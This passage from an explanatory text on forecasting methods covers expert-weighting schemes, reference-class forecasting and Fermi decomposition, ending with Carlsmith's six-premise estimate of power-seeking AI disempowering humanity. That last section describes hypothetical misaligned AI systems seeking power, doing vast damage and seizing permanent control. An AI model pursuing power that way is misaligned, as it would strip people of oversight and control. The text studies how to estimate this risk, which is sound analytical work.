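where an empty bin adds nothing. R is zero for a perfect match and grows as the shares diverge. For Anna it is 20 × (0.3 ln 6 + 0.2 ln 0.44 + 0.2 ln 0.44 + 0.3 ln 6), or about 15.0. For Ben it is about 1.5. The score is the probability that an expert whose percentiles were exactly right would get an R at least this large by bad luck. The analyst reads it from a standard distribution, the chi-square with three degrees of freedom, which gives 0.002 for Anna and 0.68 for Ben. Six of the ten true values fell outside Anna's 90% intervals,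 so she is badly overconfident.

A score of 0.68 does not mean that Ben is right 68% of the time. With ten questions, nobody can score above 0.83, because a perfect score would require splitting questions between bins. An expert whose 90% intervals caught all ten true values would score at most 0.55, because such intervals should miss one value in ten.

Cooke does not use the Brier score for this, because that score rates each question separately. Someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads gets the same Brier score whether 100 tosses produce 50 heads or 100, although 100 heads would be overwhelming evidence that the 50% was wrong.

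An expert could be statistically accurate and still useless, by always giving enormous ranges. The *information* score therefore measures how concentrated the expert's probability is, compared with spreading it evenly over the whole range of possible values. (The analyst takes the range that covers every expert's answers, plus the true value if known, and usually extends it by 10% at each end.) If rᵢ is the share of that range which bin i occupies, then

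I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 30, 50 and 70 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles scores 0.55. Percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15, so halving the width of the 90% interval roughly doubles the score. But percentiles of 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, even though the 90% interval is 60 points wide, because 45% of the probability lies between 15 and 17.

An expert's weight is proportional to her statistical accuracy times her average information score, or zero if her accuracy is below a cut-off. If Anna's information score is 2 and Ben's is 0.8, her product is about 0.004 and his is about 0.55, so Ben would get 99% of the weight without a cut-off and all of it with a cut-off of 0.05. Within a panel, information scores usually differ by a factor of about three and statistical accuracy by several orders of magnitude, so nobody can make up for poor accuracy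 by giving narrow ranges.

The cut-off is there so that an expert who answers many questions can expect to score best by stating what she really believes. The mathematics does not determine where to set it. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) describes three options: a conventional threshold such as 0.05 or 0.01, a level low enough to include every expert, or whatever level gives the combined answer the best score on the calibration questions. The last option often leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

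That happened in Colson and Cooke's main example, a 2012 study of what invasive species brought in by ships cost the US Great Lakes region. Nine experts answered 13 calibration questions and 41 real ones.

| Expert or combination | Statistical accuracy | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 6 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 65% |
| Expert 2 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 35% |
| Expert 9 | 0.000000002 | 2.34 | 0 |
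| All nine, weighted equally | 0.04 | 0.28 | |
| Weighted by performance | 0.93 | 0.42 | |

The expert who gave the narrowest ranges, number 9, was the least accurate of the nine, while the most accurate, number 6, gave the widest. Weighting the experts by performance gave an estimate of about $138 million in damage a year. Most of that was lost sport fishing, with a median of $106 million and a 5% chance of more than $800 million. Equal weights gave similar medians, but the 90% intervals were 34% wider on average.

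### How performance weights have fared

Colson and Cooke collected 33 studies that analysts carried out for clients between 2006 and March 2015. Only 87 of about 320 experts, or 27%, had a statistical accuracy above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. In earlier research that Colson and Cooke review, experts' ratings of one another correlated with experience and publications but not with performance.

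The performance-weighted combination scored higher than the equally weighted one on accuracy times information in 31 of the 33 studies. This is weak evidence, because the scores came from the same calibration questions that had set the weights. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) therefore set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, for every possible split. Performance weighting scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies. If there were no real difference, a result that lopsided would have a probability of about 0.001.

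The performance-weighted combinations won because they were more informative. On the held-back questions, they were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but only about 75% as statistically accurate. Someone who needs narrow ranges therefore has a reason to prefer performance weights, while equal weights might be a reasonable choice if the main worry is that the true value will fall outside the range.

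Later updates gave similar results. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the collection to 49 studies and 530 experts, about three quarters of whom scored below 0.05. Performance weights did better on held-back questions in 42 of the 49 studies, again with lower average accuracy (0.43 against 0.54). By 2022 Cooke had 58 studies, and performance weights did better in 53 of them, but on the same questions used to set the weights.

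### The critics and Cooke's replies

Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, first tested in 2008 whether the weights would work on new questions. He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng used the same method and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended it to 40.

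Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five of each. The experts have done equally well, so they get equal weights and the combined forecast is 50%. Now remove one tail. On the remaining nine tosses, the expert who favored heads looks four times as good, and the combined chance of tails drops to 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. The method tests this forecast on the missing tail. The same thing happens in reverse with each head, so over ten tosses the combination looks about a hundred times worse than it is, since (0.32/0.5)¹⁰ is roughly 0.01. The example uses a simpler weighting rule than the classical model, so it shows the direction of the bias but not its size in real studies.

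In a study with ten questions, holding back 20% leaves only two for the test. The weights can also vary greatly depending on which questions set them. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues tried all 560 ways of choosing 13 questions to set the weights. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them their weight ranged from 0% to 100%. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the method in general, not the weights in any particular study, and a client usually has only one study.

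Small question sets make calibration scores unreliable even without a split. With ten questions, the expected number of true values in each outer bin is only 0.5, and Hanea and Nane show that the chi-square distribution is then a poor approximation. They describe two well-calibrated experts who scored 0.83 and 0.39, although their answers differed only in four medians. Hanea and Nane advise against treating such a gap as meaningful, but the weights are proportional to the scores, so one expert would have about twice the influence of the other. They recommend at least 15 calibration questions for a typical workshop.

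Cooke grants that ten questions can reveal only large differences between experts, but argues that such differences are normal. In the 33 studies, the best expert's statistical accuracy was typically 890,000 times the worst's. That justifies discounting the worst experts, but it's a much weaker reason for giving one good expert twice the weight of another.

### Whether skill carries over to the real questions

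The weights are useful only if experts who do well on the calibration questions also do well on the questions nobody can check. For that to be true, experts must at least differ in skill and not just in luck. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned the answers to each question among imaginary experts, 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies. If luck explained the differences between experts, the real panel's average accuracy would be expected to beat 95% of the shuffled panels in only two or three studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

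So skill persists from one calibration question to the next, but there is hardly any direct evidence on whether it carries over to the questions of interest. Colson and Cooke report that researchers later observed the quantities of interest in only 2 of 45 older studies, and in none of the 33 newer ones.

The indirect evidence suggests that experts' skill transfers poorly between subjects and between types of question. Performance on general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, did not predict performance in the experts' own fields. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were good at giving percentiles tended to be worse at judging how one quantity depends on another. They conclude that calibration questions should match the real ones in format as well as subject.

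In the Great Lakes study, the calibration questions were about 2006, and government agencies published the answers soon afterwards. Some of the real questions were about the same quantities in 2025, and others were about what those quantities would have been if the St. Lawrence Seaway had never opened to ocean-going ships. Skill at the 2006 questions probably helps with the 2025 ones, but no one can check whether it helps with the hypothetical ones. Short-run calibration questions are even less like questions about a catastrophe decades away, and a tournament on such risks found little relation between forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions and their long-run views.

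### Choosing a formula for the combined answer

With or without weights, the analyst needs a formula to combine the experts' answers, and the choice of formula can matter a great deal when the answers are far apart. Suppose five experts put the chance of some catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 20% and 60%. The *median* is the middle answer, and the *arithmetic mean* is the ordinary average. To get the *geometric mean of odds*, the analyst converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. The last two columns of the table show the results if one expert gives a different answer.

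| Formula | Original answers | Lowest becomes 1 in a million | Highest becomes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16.6% | 16.6% | 22.6% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.6% | 0.9% | 5.1% |

The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the five experts is right and the analyst has no idea which. But the two highest answers supply 16 of its 16.6 percentage points, and it hardly changes whether the most optimistic expert says 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. The median limits the effect of a single extreme answer, but it doesn't reflect how far the other answers are from the middle. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to every answer, and if new evidence doubles each expert's odds, the combined odds double too, which is not generally true of the arithmetic mean. But if one expert answers zero, the result is zero whatever the other four say. The choice among these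 figures can change the result eightfold, so the individual answers belong in the report as well.

The simplest way to combine experts' estimates of a quantity is to average their percentiles. If one expert's 90% interval is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the average is 5 to 6, a range that both consider very unlikely. Averaging the full probability distributions instead keeps some probability near each expert's answer. Averaged percentiles had a statistical accuracy below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 studies, while equally weighted averages of the distributions never scored below 0.04.

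Averaging distributions also improves the best guess. A panel of 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of their combined distribution was close to 200. Across 570 such predictions, Cooke and colleagues found that the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from combining distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error from combining them with performance weights. The IDEA protocol nevertheless recommends averaging percentiles. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for people who run trials in rare diseases, calls the evidence mixed and considers averaging percentiles reasonable because it is simple and easy to interpret.

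### Language models as panellists

Lorenz and Fritz replaced the whole Delphi panel with language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Five copies of one model each play a different specialist, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer, and give estimates with their reasoning. Another copy acts as the facilitator. The process is cheap enough to repeat whenever the evidence changes.

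The quantities of interest have no known answers, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on how often various AI agents succeed at three sets of cybersecurity tasks, which can be checked. They hid one result at a time and asked the panel to predict it from the others. For two models from 2025, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, predicted and actual success rates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12.3 to 20 points. The predictions became far worse when they hid the names of the agents and the tasks, so the panels were drawing on relevant information.

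These results are good, but they come from a single round of estimates, without the feedback that defines a Delphi study. Filling a gap in a table of similar results is also easier than estimating the chance of an attack that has never happened. The panellists' ranges were often too narrow and contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks.

Lorenz and Fritz then ran two-round panels on questions that human experts had already answered. In a study of AI-assisted malware, two human panels had differed from each other by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one of those panels, and Claude Opus 4.1 came within 12.8 points of it. In a study of ransomware, the models were close to the humans on probabilities but not on open-ended counts, such as the number of attackers. For sea-level rise from melting ice sheets by 2050 under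 strong warming, both models gave medians of about 65 millimeters, roughly half the human figure of 120. These comparisons don't show which estimates were right, since the human estimates are unverified too.

Most of the models' estimates of ransom size were too low because the question was ambiguous. Four of the five panellists in each panel had started from the average payment over all successful attacks, including those in which the victim pays nothing, but the question was intended to cover only victims who pay. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the written reasons, reworded the question and ran it again, which would have been much harder if they had needed to reconvene a human panel. The rewording brought GPT-5.1's estimate within 6% of the human median.

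Agreement within a panel of this kind is poor evidence. In the ransomware study, estimates from different specialists played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average in the first round, but by only 0.5 after feedback. Estimates for the same specialist played by different models differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after. Lorenz and Fritz therefore suggest judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models, not by how closely the final answers agree.

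## Reference-class forecasting

When people estimate how long a project will take, they usually think about its goals, its team and the obstacles they can foresee. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo call this the *inside view*. Someone who takes the *outside view* sets those details aside and asks how similar projects turned out. Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that neglecting the results of similar cases is perhaps the major source of error in forecasting. Reference-class forecasting is a procedure for using those results. The *reference class* is a set of past cases similar enough to the new one that the frequency of an outcome among them can inform its probability in the new case.

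*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells an example from Kahneman's career. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member privately guessed how long the work would take, and the guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had done. He realized that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly weaker than average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result. The expert had already known about the other teams when he made his own guess, but had not used that knowledge.

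### From a class to a forecast

The forecaster works through four steps:

1. Choose a class of past cases, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Collect the outcomes and work out their distribution.
3. Place the new case in that distribution, at the average unless there is a reason to put it elsewhere.
4. Adjust for evidence about the new case.

Flyvbjerg folds the adjustment into the third step. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) has a version in which the forecaster makes an intuitive estimate and then corrects it toward the class average. In its simplest form, the correction is

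adjusted estimate = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

where r runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well such estimates have predicted outcomes in the past. If the curriculum teams that finished took 8.5 years on average, and r is 0.2, a guess of 2 years becomes 8.5 + 0.2 × (2 − 8.5), or 7.2 years.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the forecaster can adjust the odds instead. A 40% chance of giving up equals odds of 2 to 3. If weak resources are twice as common among teams that give up as among teams that finish, the odds for a team with weak resources double to 4 to 3, or a 57% chance.

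### Cost overruns and British budgets

Flyvbjerg and colleagues collected data on hundreds of transport projects. On average, rail projects cost 45% more and attracted 51% fewer passengers than forecast. Cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years. If the errors came from poor data or models, they should have averaged near zero and shrunk over time, so Flyvbjerg attributes them to optimism and to deliberate lowballing by promoters competing for funds.

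In 2003, the UK Treasury told officials to correct for optimism using data from past projects. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi then worked out how much to add to an estimate for each type of transport project. These additions, which British guidance calls "uplifts", are markups on a budget rather than changes in a risk.

| Type of project | Average overrun | Markup for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Markup for an 80% chance |
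|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 20% | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 45% | 40% | 57% |

A road estimated at £100 million therefore needs a budget of £132 million to have an 80% chance of covering its cost. The smaller markup, which gives a 50% chance, suits a funder with many projects because savings on some can cover overruns on others.

The first recorded use of reference-class forecasting was a 2004 review of a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The rail markups gave £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. The reviewers saw little justification for the promoter's lower figure. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) similarly argues that an unbiased inside view should either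 match the outside view or come with very clear evidence for the difference.

### Whether forecasts improved

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compares 39 large British transport projects approved after 2003 with 50 large public projects from an earlier Treasury review. The average overrun fell from 38% to 5%, and 62% of the newer projects finished within budget, against a target of 50%. In the United States, where planners used computer simulations of project risks instead, 53% of 68 projects finished within budget, against a target of 70%. The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* reports that British rail estimates, with markups and contingencies included, rose by only 7% on average.

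These results are less impressive than they look, because raising a budget automatically reduces the overrun. Adding 31% to every budget would turn an average overrun of 38% into one of 5%, even if nobody understood any project better. Results in Park's British sample still varied widely, from 58% under budget to 176% over. The standard deviation was 40 percentage points, about the same as in Flyvbjerg's older rail data. So the markups seem to have corrected the average error without helping anyone predict which projects would go over budget. Park's sample also left out cancelled projects, and the earlier review was not limited to transport.

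*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles and found mostly favorable results, with exceptions. The method could add little to Iceland's road forecasts, which were already good. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* found that it did not improve the estimates for Denmark's Signalling Programme. A study of 57 hydropower projects concluded that the method would have stopped some bad dams but also some good ones, with no overall economic gain. Promoters who know what markup will be applied can also cancel it out by starting with a lower estimate.

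### One event, many classes

Suppose a small hospital wants to estimate its chance of a data breach this year, and that breaches hit 4% of small organisations each year, 15% of hospitals, and 2% of organisations that use hardware security keys. The hospital belongs to all three classes. It could look only at small hospitals with security keys, but there may be just six of them. Each further detail shrinks the class until only the hospital is left, and a class of one gives no useful frequency.

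This is the *reference-class problem*. Philosophers usually treat it as a difficulty for frequentists, who define a probability as a frequency within a class. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that the other main interpretations of probability, including the Bayesian one, have versions of it. A Bayesian at the hospital still has to choose 2%, 4% or 15% as a starting probability.

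With enough data, forecasters can partly test their choice of reference class. An insurer that covers thousands of hospitals can check which groupings best predicted breaches. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem in this way when someone makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single case. In project forecasting, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) found that reference classes beat two standard methods on real projects, but according to a review by Cantarelli and colleagues, this held only when the class closely resembled the project. Another study in the review found that matching projects on more properties made forecasts more accurate but left fewer projects in each class, which made the results less reliable.

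### Events that have never happened

A reference class may contain no events. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in war between August 1945 and August 2025, so a simple count gives a yearly frequency of 0 in 80. Zero is a poor estimate of the risk, because a 1% yearly chance would produce 80 years without nuclear use 45% of the time.

*Laplace's rule of succession* starts by treating every yearly probability p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n years without an event, the estimate for the next year is the average of p, weighted by how well each value predicts the quiet record:

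∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The result also follows without calculus. Let p be a random point on a line from 0 to 1, and draw another random point for each year. The event happens in any year whose point falls below p. After n quiet years, p is the lowest of n + 1 points. The event happens next year only if the new point is the lowest of all n + 2, and the chance of that is 1/(n + 2).

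The *Jeffreys estimate* starts by weighting each value of p in proportion to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which puts more weight on values near 0 and 1. This gives 0.5/(n + 1), about half of Laplace's figure.

A third approach needs no starting assumption about p, but gives only an upper bound. The bound is the largest p that would still produce n quiet years 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

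After 80 years without an event, Laplace's rule gives a 1.2% chance of one per year, the Jeffreys estimate is 0.6%, and the upper bound is 3.7%. After n years without an event, Laplace's rule gives a chance of m/(n + m + 1) of at least one event in the next m years, which is 55% for the next century when n is 80. A constant 1.2% a year would give 71%. Laplace's rule gives a lower figure because each further year without an event reduces the annual estimate.

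These formulas use no information about the event except the length of the record. Laplace's rule, applied to 80 years without a giant eruption at Yellowstone, gives a 38% chance of one in the next 50 years. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal gives the scientific estimate as about 1 in 14,000. Geologists can do better because they have a far longer record and know something about how volcanoes work.

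### When "no event so far" is weak evidence

A year without a catastrophe is evidence of low risk only if a catastrophe could have happened that year. Researchers have worked on AI for about 70 years without causing a global catastrophe, but for most of that time their programs could not have caused one. It would be better to count occasions on which the event could have happened, such as nuclear crises or releases of highly capable AI systems, though this usually leaves a much shorter record. A record of zero events may also mean that nobody looked hard enough for them, which is one issue in the dispute over laboratories with no recorded infections.

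Survivorship bias is a problem for estimating the risk of the worst events, as it was for the collider safety argument that relied on the Earth's survival. If an event would kill everyone, anyone alive to check the record will find no past cases, whether the yearly risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. Some philosophers reply that our survival would still be surprising if the risk had been high, so it is some evidence that the risk was low. Evidence that does not depend on our survival, such as craters on the Moon for asteroid strikes, avoids the dispute. For an event that most people would survive, such as a single nuclear explosion, the bias is small.

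### Extrapolating from smaller events

Even when a catastrophe has no precedent, smaller events of the same kind may have a long record. The number of deaths per terrorist attack, for example, has a *heavy-tailed* distribution, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. A common model is the *power law*, in which the probability of a value x is proportional to x^(−α). The chance of exceeding x is then roughly proportional to x^(−(α − 1)).

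Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, fitted such models to 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. They removed the 11 September 2001 attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people in their data. They then used the remaining attacks, the largest of which killed about 500 people, to estimate the probability of an attack at least as large as the one they had removed.

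For attacks with at least ten deaths, α was about 2.4, so attacks ten times as deadly were about 25 times as rare (10^1.4 ≈ 25). Roughly 8% of attacks killed ten or more, and each of these had about a 1 in 2,600 chance of killing 2,749 or more, from (2,749/10)^(−1.4). Multiplying the two gives about 3 in 100,000 per attack. Clauset and Woodard's fuller calculation gave 2.7 in 100,000. Over 13,274 attacks, that makes the chance of at least one that deadly 1 − (1 − 0.000027)^13,274, or 30%.

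Other heavy-tailed curves fitted the data about as well, and the researchers reported each result instead of averaging them.

| Model of the largest attacks | Chance of at least one attack this large, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, starting at ten deaths | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Power law, starting point estimated from the data | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12% to 27% |
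| Log-normal | 11% | 6% to 17% |

The estimated probability varies threefold with the choice of curve, and modelling each type of weapon separately raised it to 56%. But an attack of this size is a real possibility in every version, which was Clauset and Woodard's main conclusion.

Their forecasts for 2012 to 2021 depended even more on how many attacks there would be. With 400 deadly attacks a year, the chance of another one this large was 4% to 12%. With 2,000 it was 19% to 46%, and with 10,000 it was 64% to 94%. No attack in those years was that deadly, but one decade is not enough to tell which forecast was right.

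The method assumes that a single stable process produces attacks of all sizes. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, notes that other statisticians questioned whether attacks are independent and follow the same distribution. Clauset and Woodard themselves say it would be foolish to rely on this assumption at small scales or over very long periods.

Extending the curve far beyond the data makes the problem much worse. When titotal extended the power law to an attack that kills everyone, the estimate was 3 in a billion over 50 years, a figure titotal advises readers not to take very seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation adds seven more. The exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period, and across seven orders of magnitude that difference changes the estimate by a factor of more than ten billion.

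Most of the attacks in the data involved bombs, guns or fire, which stop killing when the explosives, ammunition or fuel run out. An attack that killed everyone would probably need something that spreads by itself, such as a pathogen, and the frequency of truck bombings is weak evidence of how likely such an attack is.

### Reference classes for an AI catastrophe

People who argue about AI risk have compared advanced AI to earlier technologies, to natural hazards to species, and to the arrival of a more intelligent species. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the last comparison the gorilla problem, because gorillas' survival now depends on human decisions. The table converts such comparisons into rough probabilities of human extinction. Where the record is a count, the probabilities are calculated with Laplace's rule, which gives (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k events in n cases.

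| Reference class | Record | Implied chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal species | A typical species lasts about a million years | 1 in 10,000 per century |
| Years of human existence | No extinction in 300,000 years | 1 in 3,000 per century |
| Transforming technologies, from farming to computers | No extinction in, say, 24 cases | 3.8% for the next technology |
| Years of AI research | No extinction in 70 years | 58% over the next century |
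| Other human species that were alive when *Homo sapiens* spread | At least three, all now extinct | 80%, with no stated period |

The highest figure is 8,000 times the lowest, and every row has a flaw. The first two measure mainly natural hazards, and the second is also affected by survivorship bias. The third depends on which inventions are listed, and adding minor ones would push the figure toward zero. The 58% in the fourth comes mostly from Laplace's starting assumption, as the Jeffreys estimate for the same record is about 36%. The last row has only three cases, and researchers disagree about how far *Homo sapiens* caused those extinctions.

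As titotal points out, AI has so far caused too few deaths to give a reliable trend, although those deaths might seem a more direct reference class. Titotal adds that a trend would probably imply a very low risk of extinction because it would describe current systems, not the future ones that people worry about.

### Whether a poor class is better than none

Flyvbjerg, who defends the method, concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes beyond all precedent and that choosing a class is harder for new technologies. But a forecaster who rejects every class will probably start from an intuition with the same biases that misled the curriculum team. Cantarelli and colleagues describe how one group of researchers proposed estimating the cost of a commercial fusion power plant, which nobody has built, from other projects of similar novelty and complexity. Such a class is imperfect, but it at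 least includes the delays and redesigns that planners tend to leave out.

Forecasters can start with a reference class and then add a model of the specific case. In a simulation study that Cantarelli and colleagues review, combining the two gave smaller errors than using either alone.

This defense works best when the plausible classes give similar answers or when later evidence can overwhelm the starting point. Neither condition holds for AI extinction. Suppose two forecasters start from 1 in 10,000 and 3.8%, then agree on evidence that multiplies the odds by ten. They end up at about 1 in 1,000 and 29%, and still disagree almost as much as before. Averaging the classes does not help much. The plain average of the five figures in the table is 28%, nearly all of it from the last two rows, so the result depends on whether those rows deserve any weight. Deciding that requires a view about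 how AI could cause extinction, which is the kind of inside-view judgment the method was supposed to replace.

Defenders of reference-class forecasting have a stronger case on narrower questions with a regular record, such as how fast AI systems will improve on a given test. Simple extrapolation has beaten individual forecasters on such questions.

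## Fermi decomposition

A forecaster who has no convincing reference class can still break the question into smaller ones. This is called *Fermi decomposition*, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was famous for quick estimates of things like the number of piano tuners in Chicago. Suppose 2.7 million people live there in households of 2.5, one household in 20 owns a piano, each piano needs tuning once a year, and a tuner can tune 1,000 a year. Then Chicago has work for about 54 tuners. The earlier formula for the expected harm from cyberattacks (attackers × attempts × chance of success × damage) is also a Fermi decomposition.

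For the probability of an event that needs several steps, the method rests on the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

The multiplication rule is exact only if each factor is conditional on the ones before it. Suppose half of all firms are careless and half are careful. Intruders break into 18% of the careless firms each year and 2% of the careful ones. Once inside, they destroy the backups in 80% of careless firms and 10% of careful ones. Averaged across all firms, the chance of a break-in is 10%, and the chance of losing the backups if one happens is 45%. Multiplying these averages gives 4.5%, which is too low. Nine in ten of the firms with a break-in are careless, so the chance of losing the backups given a break-in is 73%, and the right answer is 10% × 73%, or 7.3%.

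### How errors combine

Suppose the true value of each factor probably lies between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate. If there are n factors, each uncertain by a factor of k, the uncertainty of the product is roughly

k^√n if the errors are independent, and kⁿ if they all move together.

If six estimates are each uncertain by a factor of 3, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 15 when the errors are independent and about 700 when they are perfectly correlated. Independent errors partly cancel out, because some estimates are too high and others too low. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ on a logarithmic scale, the product of n such estimates is uncertain by a factor of 3 raised to the power √(n + n(n − 1)ρ). With six estimates, a modest correlation of 0.3 raises the uncertainty from a factor of about 15 to about 70. Such correlations are likely when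 one person makes every estimate. Someone who overrates attackers' skill, for example, will probably overestimate both how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

The formula also shows that splitting an estimate into six factors with independent errors greatly reduces the uncertainty if a direct guess would be uncertain by a factor of 100, but increases it if the guess would be uncertain by only a factor of 5.

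### Experiments on decomposition

Psychologists have mostly tested decomposition on quantities they could look up. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, randomly assigned 151 people to estimate either the quantities directly or their parts. Decomposition gave more accurate answers, especially on problems people knew little about. MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988), in *Structuring Knowledge Retrieval*, compared five levels of help, up to a complete formula with instructions for combining the parts. Accuracy generally improved as people got more help.

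In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) found that the benefit of decomposition depends on the problem. They reanalyzed 15 problems from two older studies and found that decomposition improved accuracy on the nine with extreme and uncertain answers, such as very large numbers that people guess badly, but not on the other six. In new experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems. Decomposition again helped with extreme and uncertain quantities, but it often made estimates of the others less accurate. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and Conquer?*, asked people for full probability distributions and found that decomposition improved neither accuracy nor calibration.

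Decomposition helps people estimate the number of piano tuners because they know more about households and pianos than about tuners. It's much less clear that anyone knows more about the steps to an AI catastrophe than about the catastrophe as a whole, and none of these experiments tested that. The results therefore may not apply to the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe, even though that chance is also uncertain.

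### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) used six premises to estimate the chance that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The argument concerns APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. In the table, misaligned systems are those that would seek power in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives. Each probability is conditional on the premises above it. The last column gives the combined answers of 21 superforecasters who reviewed the argument in 2023.

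| Premise | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
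| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

The reasons matter more than the figures, which Carlsmith calls unstable and subjective. Carlsmith is not certain of the second premise because collections of specialized systems might do most tasks without planning or strategic awareness. He gives the third only 40%, partly because ordinary testing should reveal many problems before deployment. On the fifth, he notes that $1 trillion in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but still very far from disempowering everyone.

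In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises. Raising each of the first five premises by about 15% of its value, so that 40% becomes 46%, would double the product. A reader who is now certain of the first premise can set it to 100%, which gives 7.9% if nothing else changes. Carlsmith's low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%.

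Reviewers disagreed far more than that. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* collects responses requested by Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Carlsmith worked. The philosopher David Thorstad put the overall risk at 0.00002%, while the answers of Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, implied more than 77%, which is nearly four million times as high.

The decomposition at least shows where people disagree. The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the last three much lower ones. The largest gap is on the fifth, which they put at 5% and Carlsmith at 40%, so arguing about whether APS systems are feasible would not resolve the disagreement. Their combined estimate for the whole argument was 1%, although their six figures multiply to only 0.2%. The two can differ because the medians for separate premises need not multiply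 to the median for the whole argument.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

A commenter on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* suggested that its low figure might come from the *multiple-stage fallacy*. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this term for listing many steps, giving each a moderate probability and ignoring other routes to the outcome, which makes almost anything look unlikely.

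In August 2015, for example, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination. One result can't show that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who survives five stages has shown that he is much stronger than he first appeared, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%. It is hard to account for this in advance, and people who don't will give later steps probabilities that are too low.

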